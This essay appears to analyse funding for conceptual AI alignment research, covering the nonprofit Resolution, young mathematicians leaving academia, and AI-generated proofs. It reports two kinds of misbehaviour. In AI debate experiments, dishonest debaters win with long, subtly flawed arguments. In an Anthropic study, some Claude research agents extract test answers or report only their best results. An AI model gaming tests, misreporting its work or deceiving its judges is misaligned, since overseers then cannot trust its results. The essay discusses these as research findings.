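Several people from the institute's alignment team have left to start Resolution, a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, leads its research. In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant, which the head of Coefficient Giving called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution explains that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing it needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution promises salaries well above those at universities and nonprofits, though it won't match the equity AI companies offer.

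Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution's founders want to have reasons to expect that it will behave well. One such reason is a proof that a training method becomes safe if the training is long enough and certain assumptions hold. Resolution hopes to prove this for simplified models and then make actual training resemble them as closely as possible. It doesn't expect to prove it for real neural networks.

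In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example of what theory is for. Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides, a less capable judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. Debate is useful only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. When Beth Barnes tested it at OpenAI with people arguing about physics problems, some dishonest debaters won with long, complicated arguments that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't answer when the dishonest one asked where it was.

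The problem gets worse as arguments get longer. If an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and the honest debater has time to check ten, the mistake goes unnoticed nine times out of ten. Irving says nobody has a good solution. Experiments exposed the flaw, but current models can keep up a debate for only a few turns, so researchers can learn little about a superintelligent debater by testing them. They can already describe such a debater mathematically, though, and try to prove which rules would let the honest side win.

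This is conceptual work in the broad sense, although researchers in agent foundations mostly ask more general questions. Resolution's plans include agent foundations as one topic within game theory, alongside several areas closer to neural network training. Resolution expects to apply some of its ideas to existing language models. The balance could change, because research directors will have a lot of freedom and the areas covered will depend on who joins. Resolution launched in June 2026, and its two announcements describe plans rather than findings.

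Resolution's plan to hire the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years will be a useful test of whether money can buy researchers, since only a few dozen people now do conceptual research full time. But it began by bringing together people who already worked on alignment, at the institute and at a nonprofit called Timaeus. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus, so established mathematicians do sometimes move into alignment research.

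Resolution acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams makes it hard to spend money in this field, and that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring. If most of its staff come from small alignment groups, they may work faster with better pay and more computing, but the field will have hardly any more researchers and may lose some mentors. If many come from universities and technology companies, the grant will be good evidence that money can increase the number of alignment researchers within two years. A list of where each employee worked before would show which happened.

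### Mathematicians who may leave academia

Resolution is hiring while many young mathematicians have doubts about their careers. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs, conducted in September and early October. In it, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months.

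The survey didn't measure how much less likely people were to stay, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. The invitation spread through departmental email lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues call the result an informal temperature check. Almost everyone replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so opinions may have changed since.

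Few of these people seem to be planning to move into alignment research. Brandenberger and colleagues published a random half of the written comments. In those about careers, one person was considering moving into AI safety if they became worried enough about the risk and believed they could make a difference. Others planned to carry on for now or study something more applied.

Even so, a small share could matter. Suppose 1,000 more young mathematicians than usual leave academia, 2% of them try conceptual alignment research, and a quarter of those become good at it. The field would gain five researchers, a lot for one with only a few dozen. Newcomers would still need mentors and an income while they learn.

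AI companies are recruiting from the same group. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician describes eminent colleagues joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about existential risk. The mathematician had persuaded about 20 acquaintances that the chance of catastrophe was above 5%, but had no good answer when people asked what to do. The post mainly aimed to discourage mathematicians from helping AI companies move faster, and recruiting them to alignment was only a "stretch goal".

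The replies suggest why it is hard to give them an answer. One commenter thought that many problems in agent foundations were either too vague or too difficult to make progress on, and a working mathematician who sometimes tries them agreed. For example, an agent choosing an action may need to ask what would happen if its program produced a different output from the one it actually produces. That is like asking what would follow if seven were even. The premise is impossible, so someone has to do the philosophical work of deciding what would count as a good answer before a mathematician can prove anything about it.

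Other commenters named places where mathematicians could start, including Resolution, the Alignment Research Center and Vanessa Kosoy's programme. Someone who had been out of the field for a couple of years doubted that anyone could direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter.

### Paying for proofs

The progress that has unsettled these mathematicians also lets funders buy AI research labour. In 2026, AI systems settled one famous problem after another. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, after about six weeks of work. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a language model can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

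A funder with $100,000 to spare and no good applicants can therefore pay for computing and give it to the theorists it already supports. How much this adds depends on how they spend their time. If proofs take up a share $f$ of a theorist's working time, AI makes that part $k$ times faster, and checking and interpreting the output takes up a share $r$ of the old working time, output is multiplied by

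$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k + r}.$$

If AI makes proofs 100 times faster, the gains are:

| Share of time spent on proofs | No checking needed | Checking takes 10% of the old working time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times the output | 1.2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 4.8 times |

A theorist who spends most of the week deciding what to prove gains little from faster proofs. Computing also makes a good researcher more valuable. In the middle row, without checking, hiring another theorist and paying for their computing adds as much as hiring two and a half theorists used to. Once everyone in the field has enough computing, the next $100,000 is again hard to spend well, and the shortage of people matters more than before.

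Quick AI proofs might also help researchers choose better definitions. Suppose a theorist defines a safe agent as one that never interferes with its shutdown button. An AI system could quickly point out that an agent that does nothing meets this definition, and the theorist could add a requirement that the agent do its job. Finding a subtler failure might once have taken a year. With quicker feedback, alignment would become more like the fields in which Yudkowsky's legible geniuses did well. Resolution is relying partly on this, and plans to use both proofs and experiments to filter out false progress.

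But the AI system can only look for failures that somebody has described. Resolution itself says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, that people learn to do it through long experience and intensive mentoring, and that current models are worse at it than the best human researchers. It also warns that some mistakes are very hard to catch in work that depends on research taste, and that automated research may not succeed in time.

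The Riemann proof shows why understanding matters more in alignment than in number theory. According to DeepTech, the proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer code, and a proof checker confirmed every line, but people had not yet worked out how it works. Mathematicians still know that the hypothesis is true. An equally long proof that a design is safe would rest on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and developers would have to understand those assumptions to tell whether their own system satisfied them.

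AI systems already do some alignment research well when there is a score to improve. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic reports that the agents' best method for deception beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The agents mostly improved published methods, and 98% of their proposals for sycophancy used the same published technique. Some agents cheated by extracting the test answers or reporting only their best results.

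The agents didn't have to decide what counted as deception or whether the tests measured it, and those decisions are the part of the work closest to conceptual research. Work in agent foundations usually has no score, so a person has to read and judge the argument, and may be in the same position as the judge in Barnes's debates.

There is a little evidence about AI systems proposing research questions. While one mathematician was writing an introduction to AI safety for colleagues, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, arranged in eight research agendas. The mathematician announced the public collection in the discussion of *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. Such a list could give mathematicians the well-posed questions that MIRI reportedly lacked, but an experienced researcher would have to go through it to find out how many of the problems are worth solving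 to help align an AI system.

AI also makes it harder to recognise people who could do conceptual alignment research. Funders that ask for a strong record have relied on publications, but a young researcher can now publish theorems that a model proved. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to judge mathematicians less by papers alone and more by talks, oral examinations and long collaborations. These methods would suit the field, but they require even more time from the few people able to judge such work.

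It is hard to predict how long human judgement will remain scarce. One respondent in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues now spends less time on details and more on formulating problems, but expects AI to be better at that too within a year or two. A month before the Riemann proof, Tao publicly guessed that people and AI together would settle the hypothesis around 2050. A funder who starts training theorists today, hoping they will have good judgement in two or three years, also has to guess what AI will be able to do by then.
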